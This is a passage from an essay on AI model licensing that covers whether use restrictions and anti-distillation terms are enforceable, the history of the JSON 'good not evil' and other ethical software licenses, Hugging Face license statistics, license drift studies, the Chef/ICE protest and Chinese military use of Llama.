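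Only D has broken a promise, so C has a claim against D and can also close D's account. A is in a weaker position, because D accepted C's terms and may never have heard of A. A could argue that those terms were partly for its benefit, much as the Software Freedom Conservancy argued about the GPL in its case against Vizio. Copyright wouldn't help A against D even if it protected weights, because the weights stay on C's server and D only sends requests and receives text.

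A would also struggle to prove a loss, because it gave the model away and the abuse harmed somebody else. X had a similar problem when it sued Bright Data. According to Variant, Alsup found X's claims of harm to its servers and reputation too vague, and wrote that a breach of contract without damage "is not actionable". A could ask for an injunction, but C can block D faster than a court could.

Now suppose B uploads its version with no terms at all.

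| A's claim against | If everyone passed the terms on | If B uploaded the model without terms |
|---|---|---|
| B | None | Breach of the pass-through clause, with little loss to prove |
| C | None, if C met the terms it accepted | No contract claim. Infringement only if copyright protects the weights |
| D | Breach of contract, if A can enforce D's agreement with C | None |

A court could order B to restore the terms, but that would not affect copies people had already downloaded. C has promised nothing, and neither has D unless C wrote its own ban on harassment. Courts have occasionally enforced a restriction on a physical object or a copy of a program against whoever holds it next. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for AI models or their outputs, because the developer probably has no property right in them for the restriction to attach to.

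Copyright in the weights would make the most difference here, because A could then sue C for copying without permission and ask the hosting site to take down B's upload. Meta sent takedown requests in March 2023, when unofficial copies of its first Llama model were spreading online. It used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which provides a procedure for removing infringing copies. Some people hosting the model contested the requests, and Meta eventually gave up as copies multiplied.

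### Arguments for stronger protection

Some scholars think developers have a better claim to authorship. Variant cites Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who argued in 2019 that the person who programs and trains a machine is often involved enough in the result to be its author. Developers can also point out that they now shape some of a model's behavior in fine detail. Henderson and Lemley accept this but reply that the model still learns most of its behavior automatically.

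A copyright in the weights would help more against people who copy them than against distillers, who never see them. To stop a distiller, the developer would have to show that the model's answers are adaptations of its weights, as a film may be an adaptation of a novel. The distiller could also claim fair use. The developer's best precedent against that defense would be the case against ROSS Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. A federal trial court rejected ROSS's fair use defense in February 2025, as Variant notes. But people had written those summaries, and the court said its ruling covered only non-generative AI.

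Developers might also invoke the law that helped Blizzard, which forbids circumventing technical barriers to copyrighted works. They could argue that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is such a barrier. The Copyright Office rejected a similar idea in 2024, taking the position that bypassing a model's safeguards, or removing them by fine-tuning, is not circumvention.

Trade secret law cannot protect weights that a developer has published. It can protect the weights of a hosted model, but it generally allows people to work out how a product was made if they obtained it fairly. A developer has a stronger claim against somebody who used fake accounts to get access, because the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret.

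European law may give developers more freedom to restrict use by contract. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who doubt that copyright protects weights in the European Union or Canada either. But in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court considered a company that collected flight data from Ryanair's website, whose terms visitors had to accept by ticking a box. The court held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special right in databases protected the data, the EU's database directive did not prevent Ryanair from limiting its use by contract. This is almost the reverse of Alsup's reasoning, because the lack of protection left Ryanair freer to impose terms, though national contract law could still limit them.

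Britain's 1988 copyright act goes further than American law by protecting works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work as its author, and that person could be an AI developer. A court would still have to find that a file of weights is the kind of work the act covers. The government has since consulted on abolishing this protection.

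### The search for a first lawsuit

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had sought damages or an injunction over its use restrictions. As of December 2026, none appears to have done so, even though AI companies have since made much more specific accusations.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using its Claude models to train their own, a method known as distillation. It counted 150,000 interactions by DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic called distillation generally legitimate. It objected that the companies had broken its terms of service by using networks of fake accounts, Fortune (2026) reported. After a later round of accusations, Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* noted that Anthropic had again alleged a breach of its terms but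 nothing definitely illegal.

The companies have shared these complaints with each other and with the government. OpenAI sent a memorandum about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation that breaks their terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Some officials have supported them. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. In July 2026, the director of the White House science office accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot disputes. The officials' statements may influence policy, but they don't make the terms enforceable.

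AI companies are reluctant to sue partly because an American company could win a judgment against a Chinese one and never collect it. They also have reason to fear winning, because many websites now forbid AI training in their own terms. Atkinson (2025) writes in *Putting GenAI on Notice* that owners enforce terms against scraping only loosely because it is often unclear when those terms are binding. A victory for OpenAI or Anthropic might make that clearer and so limit the data they can train on. If Anthropic sued, it would also have to explain why its terms create ordinary contract claims when it says Reddit's claims are really copyright claims.

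This explanation works less well for harmful uses. A lawsuit against somebody who makes abusive images would threaten a company's supply of training data less, and Henderson and Lemley think lawyers might take some cases for free. The simpler explanation is that the company would be paying for a lawsuit over harm that other people suffered.

*OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, which began in Massachusetts in 2025, may be the closest thing to a test. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, alleges that a competitor posed as health professionals to extract the hidden instructions OpenEvidence gives its model. Variant describes the case as a test of trade secret law. Because the case involves alleged deception, a court could decide it without ruling on whether a company may forbid an honest customer to train on a model's answers.

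A better test of distillation bans would involve an American company that opened a paid account under its own name, clicked to accept the terms, and trained a competing model on the output. If the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the court would have to choose between reasoning like Alsup's and like Thompson's. Its decision would bind federal courts in California, where many AI companies are based. The disagreement with the Seventh Circuit's approach might remain until the U.S. Supreme Court resolved it.

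The best test of responsible-use terms would be a lawsuit against a company that accepted a license on the developer's official download page, then used the model to make fake sexual images of real people and sold them. Nobody could seriously dispute that the company had agreed to the license or that the license forbade this use, so the court would have to decide whether copyright law preempts the claim and whether a developer that has lost no money can get an injunction.

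Either dispute could go to arbitration if the company's terms require it, and the arbitrator's decision would not bind any court. Newman and Sawicki found that many arbitration clauses exempt intellectual property disputes. But a company that sues for breach of contract because it has no copyright may have trouble using that exemption.

A developer could find out whether copyright protects weights without suing a user. It could apply to register the weights and, if the Copyright Office refused, challenge the refusal in court, as Stephen Thaler did over a picture made by his AI system. The developer would have to explain which parts of the model its employees had created and which the training process had produced. A company that doubts its weights are protected may prefer not to apply, because a license can still deter cautious users while the question is unsettled.

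## Who adopts use-restricted licenses and who avoids them

Use restrictions can affect which software people choose even if no court has tested them. Stallman predicted that they would drive most users away, and organizations that distribute software have mostly avoided them, as he expected. But people have shared tens of thousands of AI models under licenses with use restrictions.

### One sentence in the JSON license

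JSON is a simple text format that programs use to exchange data. Douglas Crockford, who named it and wrote its specification, put a sample program for reading it on his website in late 2002. He released it under the MIT license, which permits almost anything, but added a line requiring people to use the software for good and not evil. The US president was then pursuing "evil-doers" in the new war on terror, and Crockford joked in *The JSON Saga* (2011) that he felt he should do his part. He added the same line to his later programs, including JSLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and JSMin, which makes the code smaller.

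About once a year, someone wrote to Crockford refusing to use his software because another person might consider their purpose evil. He answered that the license must be working. IBM's lawyers also wrote about once a year. They were fairly sure that IBM would not use the software for evil, but they couldn't vouch for its customers. Crockford gave permission for "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions, to use JSLint for evil", and IBM's lawyer thanked him. *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil*, a March 2010 message on a Debian mailing list, quoted the exchange.

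IBM's request was reasonable even if its lawyers knew the clause was a joke, because a company that passes software on to thousands of customers can't know how they will all use it. But the exception helped only IBM. Crockford had made a more useful exception in 2006, when he released a copy of his Java library under the Apache license so that an Apache project could include it (Bourg, 2014, *Bug#721072*). Many other projects kept using the version with the clause.

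### The distributors' refusals

In December 2009 Google Code, Google's site for hosting open-source projects, banned a PHP version of JSMin. *Etherpad source includes JSMin, which Google Code doesn't allow* (2009), written by that version's developer, reports that a week later the code for Etherpad, a shared text editor Google had recently bought, appeared on Google Code with at least two copies of JSMin. Google's Chris DiBona asked the Etherpad team to remove them. Several other projects that Google sponsored had the same problem. GitHub seemed willing to host JSMin, so developers whom Google turned away could use GitHub instead.

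Google (2010) explained that Google Code had offered only a few licenses because it thought the growing number of open-source licenses was a burden on developers. In September 2010, it began to accept any license that the Open Source Initiative had approved, which still excluded Crockford's license.

Google also removed Crockford's Java library from its Android operating system, in a change that Wilson (2010) titled *Removing the non-free org.json implementation*. The Android team wrote a replacement from scratch, which Debian packages as *libandroid-json-java* and describes as a rewrite of the "evil licensed" original.

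Fedora's developers refused JSMin at about the same time as Google Code did. Bridon (2009), in *Good, not Evil in jsmin-php*, had asked about a Python version and received the same answer. When Mauchin (2019) raised the license with them again, another developer replied that it was on Fedora's list of bad licenses.

One Debian developer called the objection to the clause "over-picky" and suggested simply declaring that using Debian is not evil. Wise (2012), in *use of json.org in biojava3-ws*, replied that the participants in Debian's legal discussions had agreed every time that the license was not free, and that "evil" was subjective enough to cover producing Debian itself.

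The refusal caused Debian inconvenience. Reichle-Schmehl (2010), in *Bug#585468*, reported a "serious" defect in a package because of one JavaScript file. In November 2012 another developer filed reports against every affected package. The maintainer of Transmission, a popular file-sharing program, could not replace the library before the next release and expected to move the program to Debian's "non-free" section. Tagliamonte (2012), in *RFC on MBF*, answered that Crockford was serious about the clause and that he mocked people who wanted it removed. According to *Lintian tag*, Debian now has a program that looks for the license and reports it as an error, so developers don't have to debate each new case.

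### Apache's change of mind

The Apache Software Foundation accepted the JSON license for years. It considered the license's use restriction "clearly a joke", according to Black Duck, a company that scans software for license problems. In October 2016 one of its members, Ted Dunning, asked it to reconsider because the license was "substantially hindering downstream adoption", as Fontana recounts in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*. On November 3 Apache moved the license to Category X, its list of licenses not allowed in its projects.

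The decision stopped Hadoop, Hive and Spark, three widely used programs for processing large amounts of data, from publishing new versions. Gates (2016), in *A grace period for getting rid of JSON license jars*, asked for six months to switch, warning that the alternative libraries behaved slightly differently, so the projects would have to test them and change their own code. Jagielski (2016), in *JSON License and Apache Projects*, gave existing users until April 30, 2017, and barred everyone else immediately.

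Apache's officials and documents give different reasons for the ban. Dunning cited adoption. Jagielski, who was in charge of legal affairs, wrote that there had been no real "outcry" from users, and based the ban on the fact that the Open Source Initiative had not approved the license. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF 3rd Party License Policy* lists the license as "nonsensical". Its reasons are that such licenses don't say who decides what counts as evil, and that Apache does not want to surprise people who build on its software. Clearer wording would not have made the license acceptable, because the policy also bars licenses with plainly commercial use restrictions.

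Dunning's and Jagielski's accounts can both be true if the people who avoided the software never complained to Apache. Black Duck quotes a participant who said, when Apache later banned two other joke licenses, that the issue was the "perception of risk by the more conservative" of its users. If Apache wants everyone to be able to use its software, it has to satisfy its users' most cautious lawyers, even if most companies would have ignored the clause.

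Most projects containing Crockford's code did not belong to Apache. Black Duck found JSON-licensed components in over 2,300 projects and in some versions of Java.

### The library without the clause

In 2022 Crockford gave up the restriction on the Java library, and at his request the maintainers replaced the license with a statement that the code was in the public domain. The record of the change, *update copyright*, gives no reason for it.

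Some users objected to more than the ban on evil, and still couldn't use the library once it was in the public domain. In *License change request*, a developer who wanted to use it in NATS.io, a messaging system, explained that public domain is not a license and that countries interpret it differently. "The lawyers just don't want to deal with it," the developer wrote. Crockford thought it ridiculous for programmers to argue about international law, and advised anyone who found the public domain too restrictive not to use the code. According to JSON-java's project page, *JSON in Java*, corporate legal departments can now treat the code as if it had one of two standard licenses.

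The case therefore involves at least three reasons for avoiding a license. IBM was worried about liability, but its lawyers had read the clause and still wanted the software, so an exception was enough. Debian and Fedora refused as a matter of policy. An exception for them would not have helped, because they promise the same freedom to everyone who receives their software. The lawyers in the NATS.io case objected to the cost of reviewing unfamiliar terms, even though those terms restricted nothing. Black Duck estimates that the 20 most common licenses cover about 98 percent of open-source software, so a lawyer who knows those rarely has to study another.

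An ethical licensor could reduce the cost of review by using a standard text and the fear of liability by defining the forbidden acts precisely. Neither step would change the policies of Debian, Fedora or Apache.

Projects with license policies do not always follow them. Jenkins, a tool that automates building and testing software, requires its plugins to be free and open source. After Crockford's change, a developer counted 473 plugins that depended on his Java library, directly or through other components, including 67 that depended directly on versions with the old license. Another participant in the discussion, titled *JSON license*, thought the risk was low but worth some effort to fix.

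### How a corporate lawyer reads an ethical license

The JSON license might be a poor guide to ethical licenses, because many people thought it was a joke. The Hippocratic License is plainly serious. In 2020 vcr, a testing tool for programs written in Ruby, adopted it. Over 15,000 code repositories depended on vcr. In Sonar's *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use*, a lawyer whose company used vcr described how clients might react.

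The lawyer expected most users not to notice the change. They would carry on as before, perhaps infringing copyright without knowing it, and vcr's authors would not achieve their ethical aims. More careful companies would find that the new license was not on their list of approved licenses and stay on the last version of vcr released under the old one. Only a very small number would read the license text.

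Those few would look first for a reason to reject it. An early version gave them an obvious one by prohibiting harm to other people's "economic well-being", since a successful company usually harms its competitors. Version 2.0 removed this problem but let the developer end the license over any alleged violation of human rights, without proof. It also required users to obey the law. The lawyer imagined the Linux kernel under such a license. A company that accidentally broke a labor law would normally pay a fine, but under this license it might also lose the right to run the software its whole business depended on.

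The lawyer also thought that a well-meaning nonprofit might find the license harder to accept than an unscrupulous business would. The nonprofit would try to respect the spirit of the terms and might conclude that it couldn't, while the business would exploit any ambiguity. If that is right, the license deters the users its author has least reason to fear. The lawyer sympathized with the license's goals but kept the company on the older version of vcr.

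This is one lawyer's forecast, not a survey, but it fits the JSON case well. Debian and Apache checked a list, while the Jenkins plugins still had an old license that apparently nobody had looked at.

There seems to be no reliable count of projects under the Hippocratic License. The 15,000 repositories that depended on vcr shouldn't be counted, because their owners had not chosen the license and many probably never used the versions of vcr that it covered. RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) found that even the restrictive commercial licenses used by some database companies were too rare to measure reliably. Ethical licenses are probably rarer still, since they have no such companies behind them.

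### Counting restricted AI models

Use restrictions are much more common among AI models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lets people label each one with a license, and researchers have counted the labels in different ways.

McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models in their 2025 paper. A year later, RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* covered about 2.9 million. Toscano looked at about 20,000, which he found by searching for models tagged "open" or "open source".

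| | McDuff and colleagues, May 2025 | Toscano, October 2025 | RedMonk, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 1.7 million | About 20,000 tagged as open | About 2.9 million |
| Models with no license | About 62 percent | Nearly 60 percent | Nearly 70 percent |
| Restricted models | 12.1 percent of licensed models | A small but growing share with custom terms | OpenRAIL is the third most common family |
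| Open-source licenses | 61.5 percent of licensed models | Apache 2.0 alone covers about 23 percent of the sample | Over two thirds of licensed models |

The percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. McDuff and colleagues' 12.1 percent is a share of the almost 650,000 models on which they found a license. That is about 79,000 models, or less than 5 percent of everything they examined. Toscano's 23 percent for Apache 2.0 looks low next to the other figures for open-source licenses because his total includes models with no license. Among the licensed models, Apache's share would be more than half.

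The two counts also define their categories differently. McDuff and colleagues counted any license with behavioral-use clauses, whether or not its name included RAIL, so Meta's Llama license belongs in their 12.1 percent. RedMonk counted licenses written for a particular model separately, so its OpenRAIL category excludes Llama's. McDuff and colleagues counted four well-known license families as open source, while RedMonk counted every license the Open Source Initiative had approved.

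All three counts also rely on labels that may be wrong. RedMonk points out that some people put an Apache label on models they trained using Llama, although they have no right to offer those terms. Restricted models are therefore probably more common than the labels suggest.

The trend in adoption is not entirely clear. A 2024 paper by McDuff and colleagues found that the share of models with behavioral-use licenses rose from almost nothing to over 20 percent in the 18 months from mid-2022. Their later paper describes adoption as increasing, and the number of models with these licenses may well be growing each year. But if the two papers measured the same thing, the share had fallen by nearly half by 2025.

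### Why restrictions are common on AI models

One explanation is that most people who publish a model did not really choose its license. Toscano found that few developers build a model from scratch. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion or Llama is supposed to keep the original restrictions, so one developer's decision can be counted thousands of times. McDuff and colleagues also credit the major developers with much of the adoption. But this repetition inflates the open-source figures as well. Alibaba's Qwen models, many of which have Apache licenses, were the most common starting point in Toscano's research, and about 2.5 percent of all models on Hugging Face built on them.

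Platforms also influence which licenses people choose. The software that creates new packages for npm, the largest collection of JavaScript code, used to fill in a little-known license called ISC unless the programmer changed it. In its study of open-source licensing, RedMonk found ISC 31 times as common in a database made up mostly of npm packages as on GitHub. Google Code and SourceForge turned away projects with use restrictions, whereas Hugging Face accepts them and helped create OpenRAIL, so RedMonk finds the popularity of OpenRAIL licenses there unsurprising. But Hugging Face also lets people publish a model without any license, and most of them do, so the license options it offers can affect only the minority who choose one.

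The third explanation is that restricted software is easier to avoid when a substitute exists. Crockford said that a program for reading JSON takes so little code that volunteers wrote versions for many languages. Android's team wrote its own, and *open json* describes how other projects could then use that code instead of his. Stable Diffusion was much harder to replace in 2022, because somebody would have had to pay to train an equally good image generator. Companies that would have rejected a restricted code library might have accepted a restricted model because they had no good alternative.

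I find this explanation the most convincing for companies, because it also fits the exceptions in the software record. IBM asked for permission instead of giving up JSLint, and Transmission's maintainer kept the restricted library because replacing it would have taken too long. The explanation also predicts that restricted models should lose share once good unrestricted ones appear, which is consistent with the fall from 20 percent to 12. But that fall is also consistent with inheritance, since a popular unrestricted model produces unrestricted derivatives even if nobody cares about the license. Neither explanation accounts for much of what hobbyists do, and they make up a large part of Hugging Face's users and mostly have no lawyers to object.

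### The move to permissive terms

Other large developers dropped their restrictions before Google and Meta did so in 2026 with Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. DeepSeek dropped its restrictions with R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 that April. Alibaba's earlier restrictions were mainly commercial, and Toscano cites a Qwen license that limited use in products with over 100 million active users. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Google removed JSMin from its hosting site in 2009 over a use restriction, but it kept restrictions on its own Gemma models until Gemma 4.

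Google's stated reason, that developers want clarity, is similar to the complaint about the cost of legal review in the NATS.io case. More generally, McDuff and colleagues think developers do care how people use their models but are struggling with the uncertainty of clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court. Competition probably matters too. Once DeepSeek and Alibaba offered strong models without restrictions, a company could avoid Llama's or Gemma's terms without settling for a much worse model.

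Use restrictions can also limit how developers license their own later releases. The Dolma dataset first had a license with behavioral-use clauses. Its publisher then switched to an open data license, and McDuff and colleagues report that this made it possible to release OLMo, a family of models trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

Not all developers have moved in the same direction. McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion switched from a behavioral-use license to an open-source one and back. Microsoft publishes its Phi models under open-source licenses but asks users to obey the law and think carefully about high-risk uses. This advice is not binding, so Microsoft can express its concern without putting off a company's lawyers. RedMonk notes that some Kimi and Mistral models have a "Modified MIT License" whose changes mean it is no longer open source. A company that checks only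 the license's name could easily miss those changes.

### What would show whether restrictions cost adoption

None of these figures shows how many users a restriction drives away. R1 became far better known than V3, but it was also a different model, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of the MIT license. Any comparison between Gemma 4 and earlier versions has the same problem.

The best evidence would come from work that stayed the same while its license changed. For Crockford's Java library, researchers could count the organizations using it before and after its license changed in September 2022, and compare the trend with that of similar libraries. Download counts would be less reliable because automated systems account for many downloads. For vcr, they could compare how many users stayed on the last version with the old license with how many usually put off an update. An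 AI developer could go further and offer identical weights under two licenses. Hugging Face could test the effect of its license menu by randomizing the order of the licenses for people uploading a new model.

Companies' legal departments already have some of the missing information, since they know which components they rejected, why, and what they used instead. A standard like IEEE 2840 might bring back many of the lost users if most of the rejections were for unfamiliar wording, but it would help very little if most came from a rule against any restriction.

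Even a precise count of lost users wouldn't show how much harm a use restriction does, because the restriction is meant to turn some users away. It does harm if a hospital rejects Ana's vehicle counter because its lawyers dislike the license, but it does what Ana wanted if the company rejecting the program had planned to track drivers. Both appear in the download figures as one fewer user. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to ask those who rejected the program how they had planned to use it, and some would have reason to lie.

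## Whether the terms survive copying and change what users do

A company that adopts Ana's vehicle counter may never learn that the license forbids tracking drivers, because somebody left the license out when copying the program. Or the company may read the restriction and track drivers anyway. Better record-keeping might fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help with the second. There is also much better evidence on the first, because researchers can count license files, but nobody has counted the people who gave up a plan because of a license.

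### From Hugging Face to GitHub

License drift is the loss or replacement of license terms as people copy a work and build it into other products. Jewitt, Li and colleagues measured it in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). They collected data on 1.6 million models and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face. They searched GitHub for Python files that named one of these models, then analyzed the code to check that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in about 136,000 projects. They used a scanner to find the license texts in each project and compared these with the model's license.

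They counted 362,424 links between a model and a project, and judged that 128,568 of them, or 35.5 percent, violated the model's license. Only 0.4 percent of the links from models under AI-specific licenses, the group that includes OpenRAIL, led to a project that also had an AI-specific license. Nearly all the others led to projects with a permissive license, such as MIT.

The 35.5 percent violation rate depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues read AI licenses, which is as requiring any application that uses the model to include the model's license, even if the application's own code has a different one. Links from an AI license to a permissive one account for 109,214 of the violations, or 30 percent of all the links in the study. If these links didn't count as violations, the rate would be about 5 percent. The researchers also tried the European Commission's compatibility table, which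 does not account for the use restrictions in AI licenses, and got 3.2 percent.

The rule makes sense for a project that contains the weights, since OpenRAIL-M's pass-through clause covers distribution. But a program can use a model without containing it. Often the code gives only the model's name, and the user's computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs. A programmer who puts an MIT license on that code is licensing only the code. The researchers' preliminary figures support this reading. They found that 81.5 percent of projects using a proprietary model through its provider's servers also have permissive licenses, and nobody would conclude that those licenses cover the provider's model.

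A permissive label also doesn't show that anyone has used the model for something forbidden. An MIT-licensed program might use Stable Diffusion only to draw birthday cards, for example. But the audit shows that people who find such a program on GitHub will rarely see the model's restrictions there. They would have to look up the model on Hugging Face, which most users of a birthday-card program have no reason to do.

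License drift matters most legally when someone fine-tunes a restricted model and uploads it without the terms. RedMonk found Apache labels on Llama-based models, which shows that this happens, but the audit did not measure how often, and nobody seems to have a reliable rate.

### Permissive licenses get lost too

Permissive licenses also tend to lose their terms, so dislike of use restrictions alone probably doesn't explain why people drop them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, covers work labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, licenses that mainly require people to keep the license text and the copyright notice. Of 4,077 such models, only 4.2 percent came with the full license text, and 3.2 percent had both the text and a notice naming the copyright owner.

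The researchers then followed the few models that had both. In 121 of 2,104 links from such a model to an application, or 5.75 percent, the application kept the notice. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier 0.4 percent, which measures whether projects have a certain type of license. But both figures are low enough to suggest that programmers rarely copy any terms from a model into an application, whatever the terms require.

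This is probably due more to habit than to defiance. Programmers on GitHub usually add a license file, and 92 percent of the applications had the full text of their own license. On Hugging Face, people usually just label the model's page with the license, and 93.4 percent of the models in the study had no separate license file. A programmer who wants to pass on a model's license text may therefore have nothing to copy. One Apache-labeled model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lacked the full text even though 907 applications used it. Even among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organizations on the site, only seven had both the license text and a notice.

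The researchers probably missed some licenses, because they searched only files with names like LICENSE or README. When they checked this method against full scans, it found at least some of the license information in 93.6 percent of cases. They also counted a notice as preserved only if the wording matched. These errors are too small to explain why over 90 percent of the models lacked a license text.

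This is fairly good news for people who write use restrictions. If programmers leave out the terms from habit, a site like Hugging Face could prevent much of the loss by adding the full license text whenever somebody picks a label. It would be harder to stop programmers who were removing the terms on purpose.

### The Anti-996 License

A restriction can also stay attached to the software and still change very little. The Anti-996 License takes its name from a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, that had become common at Chinese technology companies. On March 26, 2019, an anonymous programmer started a GitHub project called 996.ICU to protest the schedule. Within a week, 100,000 people had bookmarked the project. Volunteers compiled a blacklist of companies with long hours and a whitelist of better employers.

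Two days after the project began, a participant proposed a license that would keep software away from companies on the 996 schedule. Katt Gu, who had a law degree, drafted one in about seven hours, according to her husband and collaborator, Yan (2019), in *The Free Software Movement and the New Form of Labor*. The text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *"Anti 996" License Version 1.0 (Draft)*, lets people use the work for any purpose on three conditions:

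- They must display the license on every copy they pass on.
- They must obey the labor laws of the place where they are registered or operate, whichever are stricter. Where no enforceable laws exist, they must follow core international labor standards.
- They must not get employees to sign away their rights under those laws, or stop them from reporting violations to the copyright owner.

Like version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License, these terms apply to a company's conduct even if it doesn't involve the software. They are clearer than many ethical terms because labor laws usually set a number of hours.

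Gu and Yan saw the license as a kind of trap for companies that overworked their staff, Motherboard reported. Yan expected it to put financial pressure on them. Ordinary penalties for breaking labor law were too small to worry a large technology company. But if the company was also infringing the copyright in programs it relied on, it could owe much larger damages, and any employee could alert the copyright owner.

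The license could trap companies only if they found the software under it hard to avoid. Yan imagined it covering one hundredth as many projects as the MIT license. Quartz counted more than 90 projects early on, and Yan later reported hundreds, some of them very popular. The MIT license covers far more than tens of thousands of projects, so hundreds was still far below his target.

The legal theory was also doubtful, at least in the United States. The license labels its terms as conditions, but making somebody work on a Saturday involves no copying, so it would not infringe the copyright under the Ninth Circuit's test. Yan himself worried that volunteers could not afford to enforce the license. He also thought companies might buy up copyrights to sue their rivals, and that the overworked employees might then not get a fair share of the damages. No lawsuit over the license seems to have followed.

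The blacklist seems to have bothered companies more than the license did. Yan reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to get its name removed, and that participants caught some companies forging evidence. The project also named Youzan, an e-commerce company whose chief executive had publicly defended adopting the schedule. South China Morning Post's *'Developers' lives matter'* reports that the publicity led to a labor inspection, but that the inspectors concluded the company had not practiced 996.

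In August 2021, China's top court and its labor ministry published ten cases about overtime and other common labor disputes. In one, a courier company had fired an employee for refusing to work 996 hours. A labor arbitration commission found that the schedule broke Chinese law and ordered the company to pay 8,000 yuan (about $1,234), South China Morning Post reported. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021) explains that such cases don't bind lower courts but carry considerable weight, and that the court and the ministry told courts and arbitrators to refer to them. Employers would therefore have had a reason to rewrite their staff handbooks regardless of what software they used.

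Average hours did not fall even after that. The standard legal limit is 44 hours a week, but employees worked 47.9 in 2022 and 49 in both 2023 and 2024, according to official figures in China Daily's *Chinese firms remind employees not to unnecessarily work long hours*. *China Jobless Rate Rises More than Expected* (Sib-at, 2026) reports an average of 48.2 for July 2026. The median of monthly figures from June 2017 to June 2024 is 46.9, according to CEIC's *China Average Working Hours per Week*, so recent hours are long even for the past decade.

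These averages cover businesses of every kind, so they could hide an improvement among programmers. Hours might also have risen further without the campaign or the court's cases. But there is no evidence that the license shortened anybody's working week, and only an enormous effect would have shown up in national figures.

### The Chef protest

Programmers got a much quicker result from the American company Chef in September 2019, without using a license restriction. Chef makes software for configuring and managing servers. It had a one-year contract with ICE worth $95,500, according to Business Insider's *IT automation startup Chef says it will not renew its contract*. An activist drew attention to the contract on Twitter, and Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, learned that ICE was using code he had written, including Chef Sugar, an open-source add-on to Chef's main program. Vargo told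 Motherboard that he had trouble sleeping and could not be complicit in what he considered evil.

On September 19 Vargo deleted the code from the internet, and Chef's products stopped working for some customers. The company made its own copy to get them running again, as DevClass describes, and had fixed the problem by the next morning, according to GeekWire. Because the code was open source, Chef did not need Vargo's permission to copy it.

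Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, at first defended the contract. On September 23 he announced that the company would not renew its contracts with ICE or with Customs and Border Protection, and would give charities an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from the two agencies. In the message, published by Chef, he thanked employees who had argued for a change over the previous year. He mentioned the outage but not licensing. The Next Web (2019) wrote that the attention after the deletion almost certainly prompted the announcement.

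Vargo therefore withheld the software for less than a day, but he helped change the company's policy within four days. He can't take all the credit, because employees had already been objecting for a year. A company that depends on open-source programmers also has reason to care about their opinion.

With an ethical license, Vargo might have had a stronger legal case against Chef than Ana has against Ben, because Chef was distributing the software, not just running it. If Vargo had owned Chef Sugar and licensed it from the start on condition that nobody supply it to ICE, Chef might have infringed his copyright by restoring it for ICE. But Chef could probably have written a replacement, as Android's developers did for Crockford's library, and a lawsuit would have taken much longer than four days.

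The protest affected Chef more than ICE. Chef promised to fulfill its contracts with the agency until they expired over the following year, after which ICE could look for another supplier. Chef's chief technology officer, Corey Scobie, had argued that withholding software would not change the agency's policies. Nothing suggests he was wrong, though a programmer who mainly wanted to avoid complicity might still consider the result a success.

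### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's ban on military use of its Llama models failed more openly. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese military's main research academy, published a paper about ChatBIT, a tool they had built by fine-tuning a version of Llama 2. They had optimized it to answer questions on military subjects and hoped to use later versions for strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters reported this in November 2024 in a story that Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024).

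Meta's policy prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", so vague wording can't explain the violation. Loss of the terms through copying doesn't explain it very well either, since the researchers knew whose model they were using and named it in their paper. A separate paper, by two researchers at a state aviation company with ties to the Chinese military, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare. None of the researchers seems to have worried that Meta would respond.

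Meta's policy director, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its policy. But Meta had few ways to enforce that policy against people who already had the weights. A company spokesperson argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing over a trillion dollars in AI. If that is true, the violation did little damage and the ban could not have prevented much.

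The ban did not stop a determined foreign user in this case, but it is uncertain whether that user gained an important weapon. Reuters could not confirm how capable ChatBIT was, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they could have achieved much with only 100,000 military dialogue records.

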